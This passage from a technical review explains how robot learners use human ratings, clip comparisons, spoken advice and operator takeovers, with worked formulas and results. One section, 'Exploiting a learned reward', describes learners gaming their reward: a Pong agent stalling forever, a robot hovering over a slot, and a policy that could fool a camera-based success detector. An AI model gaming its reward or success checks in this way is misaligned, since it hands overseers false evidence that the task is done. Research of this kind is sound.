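The robot then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose its policy gives "right" 30% and "left" 70%, while the teacher has approved of "right" twice and has not rated "left". If only one can be best, the ratings give "right" 94% and "left" 6%. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, so the robot moves right 87% of the time. Nobody has to choose a schedule for reducing the teacher's weight, because the robot's own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 as it gains experience.

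Griffith and colleagues tested Policy Shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher rated every action correctly, Policy Shaping learned faster than three alternatives, including the method of adding ratings during action selection. When the teacher rated half the actions and was right 80% of the time, that method did better in Pac-Man and Policy Shaping did better in Frogger. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to more than 33,000 states without retuning the methods, Policy Shaping still helped but the alternatives had almost no effect.

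The program still needs an accurate estimate of C. When Griffith and colleagues set it to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, the learner gained almost nothing from the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead estimated C for each of eight simulated teachers during training. With an accurate estimate, the program can learn even from a teacher who is usually wrong. If C = 0.2, two disapprovals give the same probability, 0.94, as two approvals from a teacher who is right 80% of the time.

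The formula treats each rating as independent, but a real teacher can make the same mistake repeatedly. A teacher with a blocked view of the slot might approve of the same bad move five times. With C = 0.8, the program would then calculate a 99.9% probability that the move was right. The dog experiment suggests another problem. If a teacher approves of a mediocre move twice early in training and disapproves of it twice later, Δ is 0, and the program treats the move as if nobody had rated it.

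### Comparing two clips

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of reward design, identifies the main theoretical contribution of research on human feedback as recognizing that such feedback is not an ordinary reward. Learning from comparisons produces a reward without the teacher ever having to give a number. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a simulated robot or video game, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

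The program fits a neural network r̂ that assigns a reward to each step. It adds up the rewards in each clip and predicts the person's choice with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / [exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂)]

If the rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the model predicts the person will choose the first with probability 0.73. Training minimises the sum of −ln P over the clips that people chose. Choosing the first clip adds 0.31 to this sum, while choosing the second adds 1.31 and pushes the two totals towards the opposite order. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learner practises with r̂ as its reward, and its new attempts supply more clips to compare.

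Learning from 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. At three to five seconds per comparison, 700 take between 35 minutes and an hour. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, or about five hours, and the results were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It would be difficult to design a reward for a backflip by hand or to demonstrate one by remote control. However, each result with human raters comes from a single run.

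Comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips a person is predicted to prefer, but it encourages the robot to prolong an episode. Subtracting 1 encourages it to end the episode quickly, even by failing. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, partly because an ending can reveal what the task is. If episodes end when the robot succeeds, the engineer has to set the constant in some other way.

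The formula also shows only which clip has the higher total reward, not which step made it better. If a clip shows the card going into the slot, the network could assign most of the reward to the final push or to an irrelevant movement before it. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the reward for individual steps unreliable. Their method instead updates the policy using the advantage of whole segments, and it outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated manipulation and walking.

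Comparisons save the teacher time but don't necessarily shorten the robot's training. Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be practical for learners that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Collecting that much experience is reasonable in simulation but usually takes too long on a single robot arm.

### Preferences from takeovers

Some recent systems for physical robots obtain comparisons without asking people for them. When a person takes over, the system has both the action the robot was about to take and the action the person took instead. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these two actions as a comparison in which the person's action is preferred. The robot also learns from a sparse reward for success, as in HIL-SERL.

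For each recorded takeover, OHP-RL adds a term to the policy's loss:

β(s) [distance from a to the person's action − distance from a to the rejected action]

Here a is the action the policy currently proposes. Suppose the robot was about to move left at 1 cm a second and the person moved it right at 3 cm a second. Staying still gives a bracket of 3 − 1 = 2, while moving right at 2 cm a second gives 1 − 3 = −2. Training therefore pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one.

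The weight β(s) depends on the state. The program compares the critic's values for the person's action and the policy's current proposal, and uses the difference to set a target for β:

target = 1 / [1 + exp(−(Q_person − Q_policy))]

The target is 0.5 if the two values are equal, 0.62 if the person's action is better by 0.5, and 0.38 if it is worse by 0.5. A separate penalty pushes β towards zero in data from the robot's own practice, where nobody took over.

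Mo and colleagues compared OHP-RL with other methods on a real robot arm, using the same kind of 3D mouse as the Berkeley group. SILRI, a method from 2025, trains a second policy to imitate the takeovers and keeps the main policy close to it. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without human help after training.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
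| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL had a clear advantage only in the ball task, and its two-point lead over SILRI with the sandbag is too small to mean much. But OHP-RL worked better with rough guidance. When the operators only moved the arm away from danger and not towards the goal, the success rate with the sandbag fell to 30% for SILRI and 52% for OHP-RL. This fits the idea behind OHP-RL that a takeover is better evidence of what to avoid than of exactly what to do.

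Preferences were not enough on their own. Without the reinforcement learning part of the policy update, OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34% of trials. With β fixed at 0.5, it succeeded in 76%. Mo and colleagues also found that learning was harder in longer tasks and when success was difficult to recognise from the camera images.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* applies preferences to whole segments of an attempt. Its system, PACT, took an average of 63 minutes to train on five real tasks, compared with 81 minutes for HIL-SERL, and its need for human takeovers fell faster. But both PACT and OHP-RL require a teacher who can operate the robot, so they lose one of the main advantages of ratings and clip comparisons.

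### Exploiting a learned reward

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards whatever earns the most reward, including any behaviour that the reward model overrates. The reward model is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people have judged, but as the policy improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely with the same sequence of shots. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps because people can mark such behaviour down once it appears.

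More comparisons do not help if the program interprets people's choices incorrectly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that people often prefer a clip because of what they expect to happen next. The standard method can then assign reward to a step that is useful only for reaching the goal.

Their example has three states, which could represent a robot that continuously practises inserting a memory card. Say that resetting and approaching the slot takes 100 steps, holding the card over the slot for one step loses 1 point, and inserting it earns 100. A robot that inserts the card every time averages 99 points per 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose that people like clips that end with the card over the slot, because they expect it to go in, and the reward model gives that position 5 points. Inserting the card then earns 105 predicted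 points per 102 steps, or about 1 per step, while hovering over the slot earns 5 per step. The robot therefore hovers forever and actually loses 1 point per step.

Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their example, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible policy if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again. They expect similar failures in more realistic settings but have not proved a general result. The same confusion can be useful. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, Christiano and colleagues' learner did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually came before success. The confusion is more likely to harm the robot if it can keep collecting the intermediate reward without finishing the task.

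People may also be wrong about how the robot or its surroundings work. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) shows that standard methods can treat these mistaken beliefs as preferences. For example, if a teacher wrongly thinks that a card needs a hard push, the model may learn to reward force for its own sake.

A separate reward for completing the task limits these errors, since hovering over the slot never triggers it. In Mo and colleagues' tests, HACO, a method that learned from takeovers without a task reward, succeeded in at most 6% of trials on each task. But the success detector that triggers this reward is often a learned model, as are the automatic reward models that score video of the robot in place of a person. A policy could learn to hold the card at an angle that looks fully inserted in the wrist-camera images,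 so someone still has to check whether the card is in the slot.

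## Learning from suggested actions

A teacher who disapproves of a move often knows a better one. Action advice lets the teacher suggest that move while the robot stays in control. The simplest learner takes the suggested action and updates Q as if it had chosen the action itself. Torrey and Taylor describe such advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration" in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013). The teacher and the learner need to share only a set of actions, so someone across the room can say "left" to a robot that sees only through its wrist cameras.

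Suggesting actions works well when the robot has a few named actions to choose from. The memory-card arm needs six numbers ten times a second. Nobody could call those out, but a person can still see that the arm should press harder.

### "More" and "less"

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), a method in which a person signals that an action should have been larger or smaller. It is separate from the ratings-based COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues.

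Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, explain the update. The teacher's signal h is +1 for "more" or −1 for "less". It gives a direction but no amount, so the program assumes an error of fixed size e, which the engineer chooses. A second model, H, predicts the teacher's corrections and sets how much of e to apply. For a single situation, the two steps are:

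H ← H + β(h − H)

action ← action + (|H| + 0.05) h e

The 0.05 ensures that every correction has some effect. In the full method, the policy and H are both weighted sums of features. Each correction changes the weights, so it also affects similar situations. As in TAMER, the program divides each correction among several recent actions to allow for the teacher's reaction time.

In an invented example, suppose the arm presses with 5 newtons, e is 2 newtons, β is 0.5 and H starts at 0. The teacher says "more" three times. H rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the force increases by 1.1, 1.6 and 1.85 newtons, reaching 9.55. Then the teacher says "less". H drops to about −0.06, and the force falls by only 0.2 newtons. The design is based on the assumption that repeated identical corrections mean the action is far off, while a reversal means the teacher is fine-tuning.

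### From handwriting to ball-in-a-cup

Celemin and colleagues first tested the method on handwriting. Five people demonstrated six letters with a pen in front of a camera, and a robot arm learned each letter from five demonstrations. The participants then watched the arm write and corrected it with four keys, two for each axis of the page. One corrected attempt reduced the average error by 54% and five reduced it by 84%, compared with 31% for five more demonstrations. The participants' handwriting and the camera's tracking limited the quality of the demonstrations, so a better recording system might narrow the gap.

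Ball-in-a-cup is a harder test because it depends on speed and timing. The ball hangs on a string below a cup attached to the arm, and the arm has to swing the ball up and catch it. It would be dangerous for a teacher to grab the arm mid-swing to show it a better path, but pressing a key is safe.

For this task, the researchers combined COACH with policy search, which tries random variations of a whole movement, scores them and shifts the policy towards the better ones. Any corrections the teacher gave during an attempt replaced the random variations. The reward still determined how much each attempt influenced the policy, which limited the effect of bad corrections.

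Starting from one demonstration, policy search alone needed about 60 attempts to catch the ball, COACH alone needed 10, and the combination needed 15. Starting from a motionless arm, policy search needed about 170, while the two methods with a teacher each needed only about five more than they had with the demonstration. The combination was slightly slower than COACH at first but ended up performing better. Once the ball was landing in the cup, the teachers saw little to correct, but the reward kept improving the policy until about the 70th attempt. Only two people taught the robot, one of whom was a study author.

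The teachers did better with a smaller cup. An off-centre ball hit its rim, so they could see which way to correct the arm. With the large cup, they could not tell whether the ball had fallen through the centre.

A correction can also go wrong when a program converts it into joint movements. In simulated reaching tasks, people corrected the position of the arm's tip, and the program converted this into joint angles. With 50 joints, combining corrections with policy search removed 95% of the initial cost (a measure of error) in about 25 attempts, while policy search alone had removed 87% after 500. With only two joints, the arm sometimes had no suitable way to make the requested movement, and the conversion could produce a very different posture. The corrections still sped up early learning, but policy search alone overtook the combined method after 280 attempts.

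### Where one hint is worth more

Teachers cannot comment on everything, so they have to choose when to speak. Torrey and Taylor studied this by giving a trained program a fixed number of hints to pass on to a beginner. They measured the importance of a state by the gap between the best and worst actions in it, using the teacher's Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Take two invented states from the memory-card task, with two actions each:

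| State | Better action | Worse action | I(s) | Average gain from a hint to a random learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card in open air | Left, 0.50 | Right, 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Card tilted at the mouth of the slot | Straighten, 0.80 | Press, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A learner that chooses at random is wrong half the time, so a hint gains half of I(s) on average and is worth 35 times as much at the slot. But if the learner already straightens the card 98% of the time, a hint there gains only 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014, hardly more than in open air. The value of a hint therefore also depends on whether the learner was about to make a mistake. (These figures assume that the learner continues as well as the teacher would, which a beginner may not.)

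Torrey and Taylor compared four strategies:

| Strategy | When the teacher gives a hint | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Early | In every state until the hints run out | Nothing more |
| Importance-based | When I(s) reaches a threshold | The teacher's Q-values |
| Mistake-correcting | When I(s) reaches a threshold and the learner announces a wrong action | A learner that announces each action before taking it |
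| Predictive | When I(s) reaches a threshold and the teacher expects a wrong action | A model that predicts the learner's actions |

Experiments compared early, importance-based, mistake-correcting and predictive advice in Pac-Man and in the task of driving a weak car out of a valley. The Pac-Man teacher had 1,000 hints, enough for about half of one well-played game, to use over the learner's 1,000 training games. Mistake-correcting advice worked best overall, and importance-based advice did slightly better than early advice. Predictive advice came close to mistake-correcting advice in Pac-Man, where the model usually predicted about 80% of the learner's actions correctly. In the car task, the model's accuracy was only 44 to 59%, and predictive advice did no better than early advice in three of the four pairings of teacher and learner.

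A teacher can also help a learner that has the potential to outperform it. One type of Pac-Man player levelled off at about 2,600 points because its description of the game was crude, while another could reach 3,800. When the weaker type gave mistake-correcting or predictive advice, the stronger type learned faster and went on to outperform its teacher. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that both a teacher's average score and the variation in its scores relative to that average matter when choosing a teacher.

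Torrey and Taylor averaged at least 30 training runs for each result. However, they tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best. Early advice has no threshold, so it did not have this advantage. Their formula would also need changing for a robot arm. An arm has infinitely many possible motions, and one of them would almost always smash the card into the motherboard, so the gap between the best and worst actions would be large nearly everywhere. A more useful measure might compare the best action with those the robot is likely to take.

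### Asking for advice and volunteering it

Mistake-correcting advice takes few hints but a lot of the teacher's attention, because the teacher has to check every action until the hints run out. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, measured this in Pac-Man. A teacher that decided for itself when to step in had to look at about 72,000 states. When the learner had to ask for help, the teacher had to look at only about 6,400, even under the most demanding strategy. At the memory-card robot's ten steps a second, the teacher would have to watch for two hours in the first case and 11 minutes in the second.

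The learner was not very good at choosing when to ask, though. After 200 games of training with the teacher, it averaged 3,056 points when the teacher volunteered corrections in important states, and at most 2,688 with any other strategy. One of the other strategies had the learner ask when its Q-values for the available actions were close together. A small gap can mean that the learner is uncertain, but also that the choice hardly matters.

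Amir and colleagues then had the learner call the teacher when its own Q-values suggested that a state was important, and let the teacher decide whether a correction was worthwhile. The learner often called unnecessarily, but the teacher could ignore those calls. This worked as well as constant monitoring and required the teacher to look at 11% fewer states. The reduction was much larger when the learner had practised for longer beforehand. But the teaching was also spread over 140 games instead of 90. This would suit someone who is near the robot anyway, but not an expert who has come to the laboratory specially.

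Pac-Man has many moments when one wrong move ends the game. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a poorer guide to when to ask for help if the learner can easily undo its mistakes. They think the learner should then ask about unfamiliar or uncertain situations. A robot arm might therefore ask about important situations near the slot and unfamiliar ones elsewhere.

### Reusing a hint

Advice is more useful if the robot remembers it. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (2020), Zhu, Cai and colleagues note that in a noisy environment, taking a suggested action once may not be enough to learn its value. Their learners, which could explore, ask for advice or repeat earlier advice, outperformed methods that did not reuse advice. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues found that storing advice improved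 performance and reduced the number of interactions with the trainer. Rules worked about as well as advice for individual states and required far fewer interactions.

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it needs to decide which states are similar enough to share the same advice. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) sorted states into groups and stored advice for each group. When the learner would otherwise have explored at random, it could reuse the advice for the current state's group, with a probability that started at 80% and fell by 5% per step.

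In tests with simulated teachers, one teacher gave advice on 47% of steps and was right 95% of the time. In a pole-balancing task, a learner that stored this teacher's advice reached its final performance about 100 episodes sooner than one that discarded it. The benefit was smaller for a simulated household robot finding its way across a room. Another teacher was right only 47% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random between the two available actions. With that teacher, learners often failed to master pole balancing and did worse than with no advice, whether or not they stored the teacher's advice.

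Nguyen and colleagues' method sorted all combinations of cart position, cart speed, pole angle and pole speed into only three groups, so a hint that was correct in one situation could do harm in another from the same group. If a group includes poles leaning slightly left and slightly right, "push left" saves the poles leaning left but knocks down the others. Nguyen and colleagues warn that keeping advice for longer with so few groups would produce many wrong suggestions. In their experiments, the probability of reusing advice fell over time, which limited the damage.

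More groups would reduce this error, but the teacher would have to give more hints to cover them. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids fixed groups by training a separate network to imitate the advice. The program estimates this network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it, and reuses advice only where uncertainty is low. This improved learning speed and final scores in three Atari games.

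### From following instructions to working alone

Words can describe a destination or a goal as well as a single action. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, trained programs in two stages, first to follow such advice and then to act without it.

First, the learner practises simple tasks and earns reward for following advice. Learning to follow "north" is much easier than learning to solve a maze, so this stage is fairly quick. Next, a coach guides the learner through a new task. The advice still works in an unfamiliar maze because "north" means the same thing in every maze. The program records the learner's actions and uses behaviour cloning to train a second policy, which receives no advice. This transfer is the "distillation" in the title.

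Simple advice can also help a robot learn to follow more abstract advice. If a coach guides the robot with directions while recording the instruction "open the blue door", the program can train a policy to imitate those actions given only the instruction. The coach can also comment after an attempt has finished. The advice-following policy then supplies the action the robot should have taken at each step, as the expert does in DAgger, so the coach needs to make only a few comments.

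Watkins and colleagues report that their learners needed about a twentieth of the human supervision that basic reinforcement learning required. They tested only simulated tasks, including a grid world and a maze for a four-legged robot. On a physical robot, the first stage would also need a way to detect whether the robot had followed each instruction.

Pretrained robot models accept instructions in words but don't necessarily follow them. *RoboThink* (2026) tested this by giving policies feedback about a drift in the robot's motion and then the opposite feedback. One policy, Fast-WAM, changed its motion in the same way both times, so it was reacting to the presence of text and not to its meaning. RoboThink's own policy changed its motion in opposite directions.

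Correct advice can fail if it arrives too late. After a robot had carried out three chunks of actions for the wrong task, correcting the instruction led the trained policy to complete the right task in only 7% of episodes. Having the robot retrace its movements before starting again raised this to 91%, because it returned to positions from which the policy could perform the new task. Retracing cannot undo some actions, such as pouring out coffee.

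### FLEX and the reason behind a correction

A spoken correction often implies a reason that applies beyond the present movement. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, introduced FLEX, a system that uses corrections in words to change what the robot's reward measures. The reward for a path τ is a weighted sum of features, such as distance from an object:

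R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

A robot can learn the weights θ from demonstrations, but demonstrations are a poor way to choose the features φ. If a person carries coffee in a wide curve around a laptop and a bowl, the robot cannot tell which of the two the person was avoiding. The person can make this clear by saying "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

FLEX uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit the list of features in three steps. ADD writes code for a missing feature, here the distance to the laptop. GENERALIZE broadens that feature to cover all electronic devices, including a phone that nobody mentioned. MASK removes irrelevant features, such as the distance to the bowl. The robot then estimates the weights from demonstrations and plans a new path.

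The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives in a simulated grid. One could only add features, another could only remove them from a long list, and the third asked the language model to rewrite the whole list at once. In the table, a score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 means the worst.

| Edit the robot needed | FLEX | Add only | Remove only | Rewrite at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
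| Add a feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise a feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove a feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these cases to require particular edits, so the scores do not measure how often people's corrections would need each one. In longer tests, a simulated robot arm received five successive corrections, and the objects changed between them. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the alternatives got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

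Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both the add-only and remove-only systems for understanding their intentions, but its lead in ease of use was not significant. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance and showed participants the desired path, so the study did not test whether FLEX could learn a person's own preferences. They also combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. In none of these tests did anyone use FLEX to correct a physical robot live.

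Generalising from a reason carries the same risk as reusing a hint too widely. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but can fail for unusual ones. For example, someone who wants the cup kept away from one laptop may not care about the phone. FLEX also uses words only to decide which features matter, not how much, so it ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's method can handle such a correction with a few key presses, but it can't infer that the phone needs protecting too.

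## Human takeovers during robot practice

If a memory card is already tilting in the gripper, a spoken correction can arrive too late, but the teacher can use a 3D mouse to steer the arm out of trouble. This protects the card and records what a person does in situations caused by the robot's own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely cover.

### What a learner can infer from a takeover

Suppose the arm moves sensibly for 35 steps and then tilts the card over the next five. The teacher takes over for eight steps to straighten it, then lets go. Those eight steps show what to do with a tilted card. The timing of the takeover suggests that the robot's last five actions were bad. The teacher didn't intervene during the first 35 steps, so those were presumably acceptable, even if the teacher would have moved differently.

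HG-DAgger uses only the teacher's eight steps. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed it in *HG-DAgger* because people find it hard to supply the labels that DAgger needs. When a steering wheel controls the car only some of the time, the driver perceives a lag and tends to overcorrect, which makes the labels worse. In HG-DAgger, the driver has full control from takeover until handing it back. The program adds these stretches to the original demonstrations and trains a new policy by behaviour cloning.

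Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. The DAgger policy did each once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little driving data for a statistically reliable comparison.

They also used the takeovers to calibrate a warning signal. Whenever the driver took over, the program recorded how much the policy's several neural networks disagreed. It averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

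### Learning from the teacher's silence

A policy that learns only from corrections may become good at recovering from the edge of the road without learning to stay away from it. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), from *Learning from Interventions* by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, addresses this by also using the steps before the takeover. It learns a cost C(s, a) for each action in each state, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. The data impose three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

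- C(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions while the teacher stayed silent
- C(s, a) > B for the robot's last few actions before the takeover
- C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for the teacher's action a and every alternative a′

Training adds a penalty equal to the size of each violation. With B = 0, an acceptable action with a cost of 0.2 adds 0.2. If the teacher straightened the card when "straighten" had a cost of 0.3 and "press" had a cost of 0.1, the difference adds another 0.2.

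*Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), a longer version of the same work, explains that the cost function only has to separate acceptable actions from bad ones, which takes less data than learning the best action everywhere. Unlike Q, the cost function does not predict future reward. In driving tests, a robot learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of human control, about one minute's worth.

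TAMER ignores silence because a silent teacher may have stopped paying attention. EIL instead assumes that the teacher is watching and takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being acceptable. EIL also requires someone to choose how many steps before each takeover count as bad.

### Takeovers as penalties

People often find it easier to see that something is going wrong than to fix it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn not to get so close.

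RLIF gives the robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. An ordinary off-policy algorithm, RLPD, then learns from these rewards. The penalty spreads back to the actions that led to the takeover, just as a reward for success would. The teacher's actions go into the data as experience, but the robot doesn't have to copy them.

RLIF allows the robot to outperform its teacher. In a simulated hopping task, where 100 is the score of a very good policy, one teacher scored only about 15 when it controlled the robot itself. With this teacher, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. But RLIF's simulated teacher decided when to take over using a separate value function, which could be much better than its own control. HG-DAgger's teacher took over when the robot's action differed too much from its own, so the two methods received different information.

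The timing of takeovers has to be informative. In a task where a simulated hand turned a pen, RLIF averaged 78 with well-timed takeovers and 35 with random ones, while HG-DAgger averaged 54. The theory in the same paper also depends on timing. It guarantees that DAgger falls short of the best policy by no more than the teacher's shortfall plus an error term. For RLIF, the teacher's shortfall is replaced by the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the teacher's control and that of the policy the teacher judges the robot against. If the best policy is worth 1, the teacher's control 0.6 and the policy used for judging 0.9, the shortfall before adding the error term is 0.4 for DAgger and 0.1 for RLIF.

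With a person at the controls, a real arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in every test after 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, a task whose reward would be hard to program, with 95% success. However, *RLIF* gives a reward of 0 both to an arm that inserts a card into a slot and to one that hovers safely above the slot forever, so the person has to take over when the robot stalls as well as when it is about to break something.

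Other methods learn from both when a person takes over and what the person does. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward and trains a residual policy directly on the person's actions. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot that learned from takeovers and demonstrations within 15 minutes, without a reward or pretraining.

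### HIL-SERL step by step

HIL-SERL, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Science Robotics* in 2025, combines takeovers with a reward for success. For the memory card, the procedure is:

1. The operator steers the arm through the equivalent of about ten attempts and presses a button on the mouse whenever the card is fully inserted. The labelled images train the success classifier. If it makes mistakes, the operator collects more examples of the kind it gets wrong.
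2. The operator records 20 demonstrations, which go into the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from. One attempt can include several takeovers.
4. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the practice buffer. A separate process trains on the two buffers equally and regularly sends the updated policy to the robot.
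5. As the robot improves, the operator takes over less often and for shorter periods.

The learner trains more often on corrections stored in both buffers. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 transitions and the practice buffer 20,000, a transition stored in both is 11 times as likely to enter a batch as one stored only in the practice buffer. However, training does not directly reward the policy for copying the operator. The policy moves towards a correction only if the critic gives it a high value, so the policy can later abandon a clumsy correction.

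The table returns to the attempt in which the robot tilted the card:

| Method | First 35 steps | Last 5 steps before the takeover | Teacher's 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Actions to imitate |
| EIL | Cost must be at or below the threshold | Cost must be above the threshold | Must cost less than the alternatives |
| RLIF | Experience with reward 0 | Reward of −1 on the final step | Experience with reward 0 |
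| HIL-SERL | Ordinary experience | Ordinary experience | Experience that the learner samples more often |

HIL-SERL does not directly use the teacher's decision to step in. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* criticises this because an attempt that succeeds after a takeover also contains the mistake that made the takeover necessary, and the learner can partly credit that mistake for the success.

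### Why long rescues inflate value estimates

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. Suppose the robot tilts a card it is trying to insert, and the operator spends 20 steps straightening and inserting it. The critic learns to value the operator's first action at 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. This value is correct as long as the operator stays in control. But if the robot would recover from the same position only one time in ten, its own actions there are worth about 0.05.

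Early in training, the critic has little data on the robot's actions in that position and may generalise the operator's value of 0.54 to them. If it does, the next update passes 0.97 × 0.54, or about 0.53, back to the action that tilted the card. The critic then rates that mistake as a good action because a rescue followed it.

A short correction largely avoids this. If the operator straightens the card in three steps and lets go, the robot receives a reward only if it finishes the job. A failure provides the data needed to lower the critic's estimate.

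### What the corrections added

HIL-SERL succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, including assembling parts of a shelf and fitting a car dashboard with two arms. The imitation policies averaged 49.7% success. For ten tasks, these were HG-DAgger policies trained with the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers, so the difference probably comes from how the learner used the human data. For the other two, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the policies were trained by plain behaviour cloning with 50 and 200 demonstrations.

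HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except fitting a timing belt onto pulleys, which took six. The belt changes shape unpredictably while two arms handle it, and imitation succeeded in only 2% of trials on this task.

Luo and colleagues then varied the human data on three tasks:

| Human data | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping | Average |
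|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 49% average combines very different results. On the dashboard task, the robot failed completely without corrections and succeeded completely with them, but it learned to flip objects without any. Flipping is a quick, largely pre-planned motion, and Luo and colleagues considered takeovers difficult and undesirable for it. Inserting a card or fitting a dashboard requires constant adjustment, and each small error leads to a situation the demonstrations may not cover. The experiment did not test corrections without demonstrations, so it does not show whether the robot needs both.

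To see how practice made the policy reliable, Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went during memory-card training. Its paths gradually formed a funnel, wide at the varied starting positions and narrow at the slot. They also made small random changes to the robot's actions and measured how much the critic's Q-values varied. The variation grew inside the funnel, so the critic had learned where precision matters. This variation is also a practical measure of how important a state is for a robot arm, unlike Torrey and Taylor's formula.

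The policies also coped with disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open during the dashboard task, the robot grasped the part again. But these were individual demonstrations, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings or vary the conditions widely.

### The human time for one task

The hour and a half of training for the memory card does not include preparation, and it does not show how much of that time the operator spent teaching. The estimate below assumes that the operator controlled the arm for 34% of its motion, the average intervention rate that Lin and colleagues measured for HIL-SERL on five other tasks.

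| Activity | Operator's time |
|---|---|
| Collecting images for the success classifier | 5 min |
| Recording 20 demonstrations | 3 min |
| Controlling the arm during takeovers | 18 min |
| Watching the arm practise | 35 min |
| Waiting during resets, computation and pauses | 37 min |

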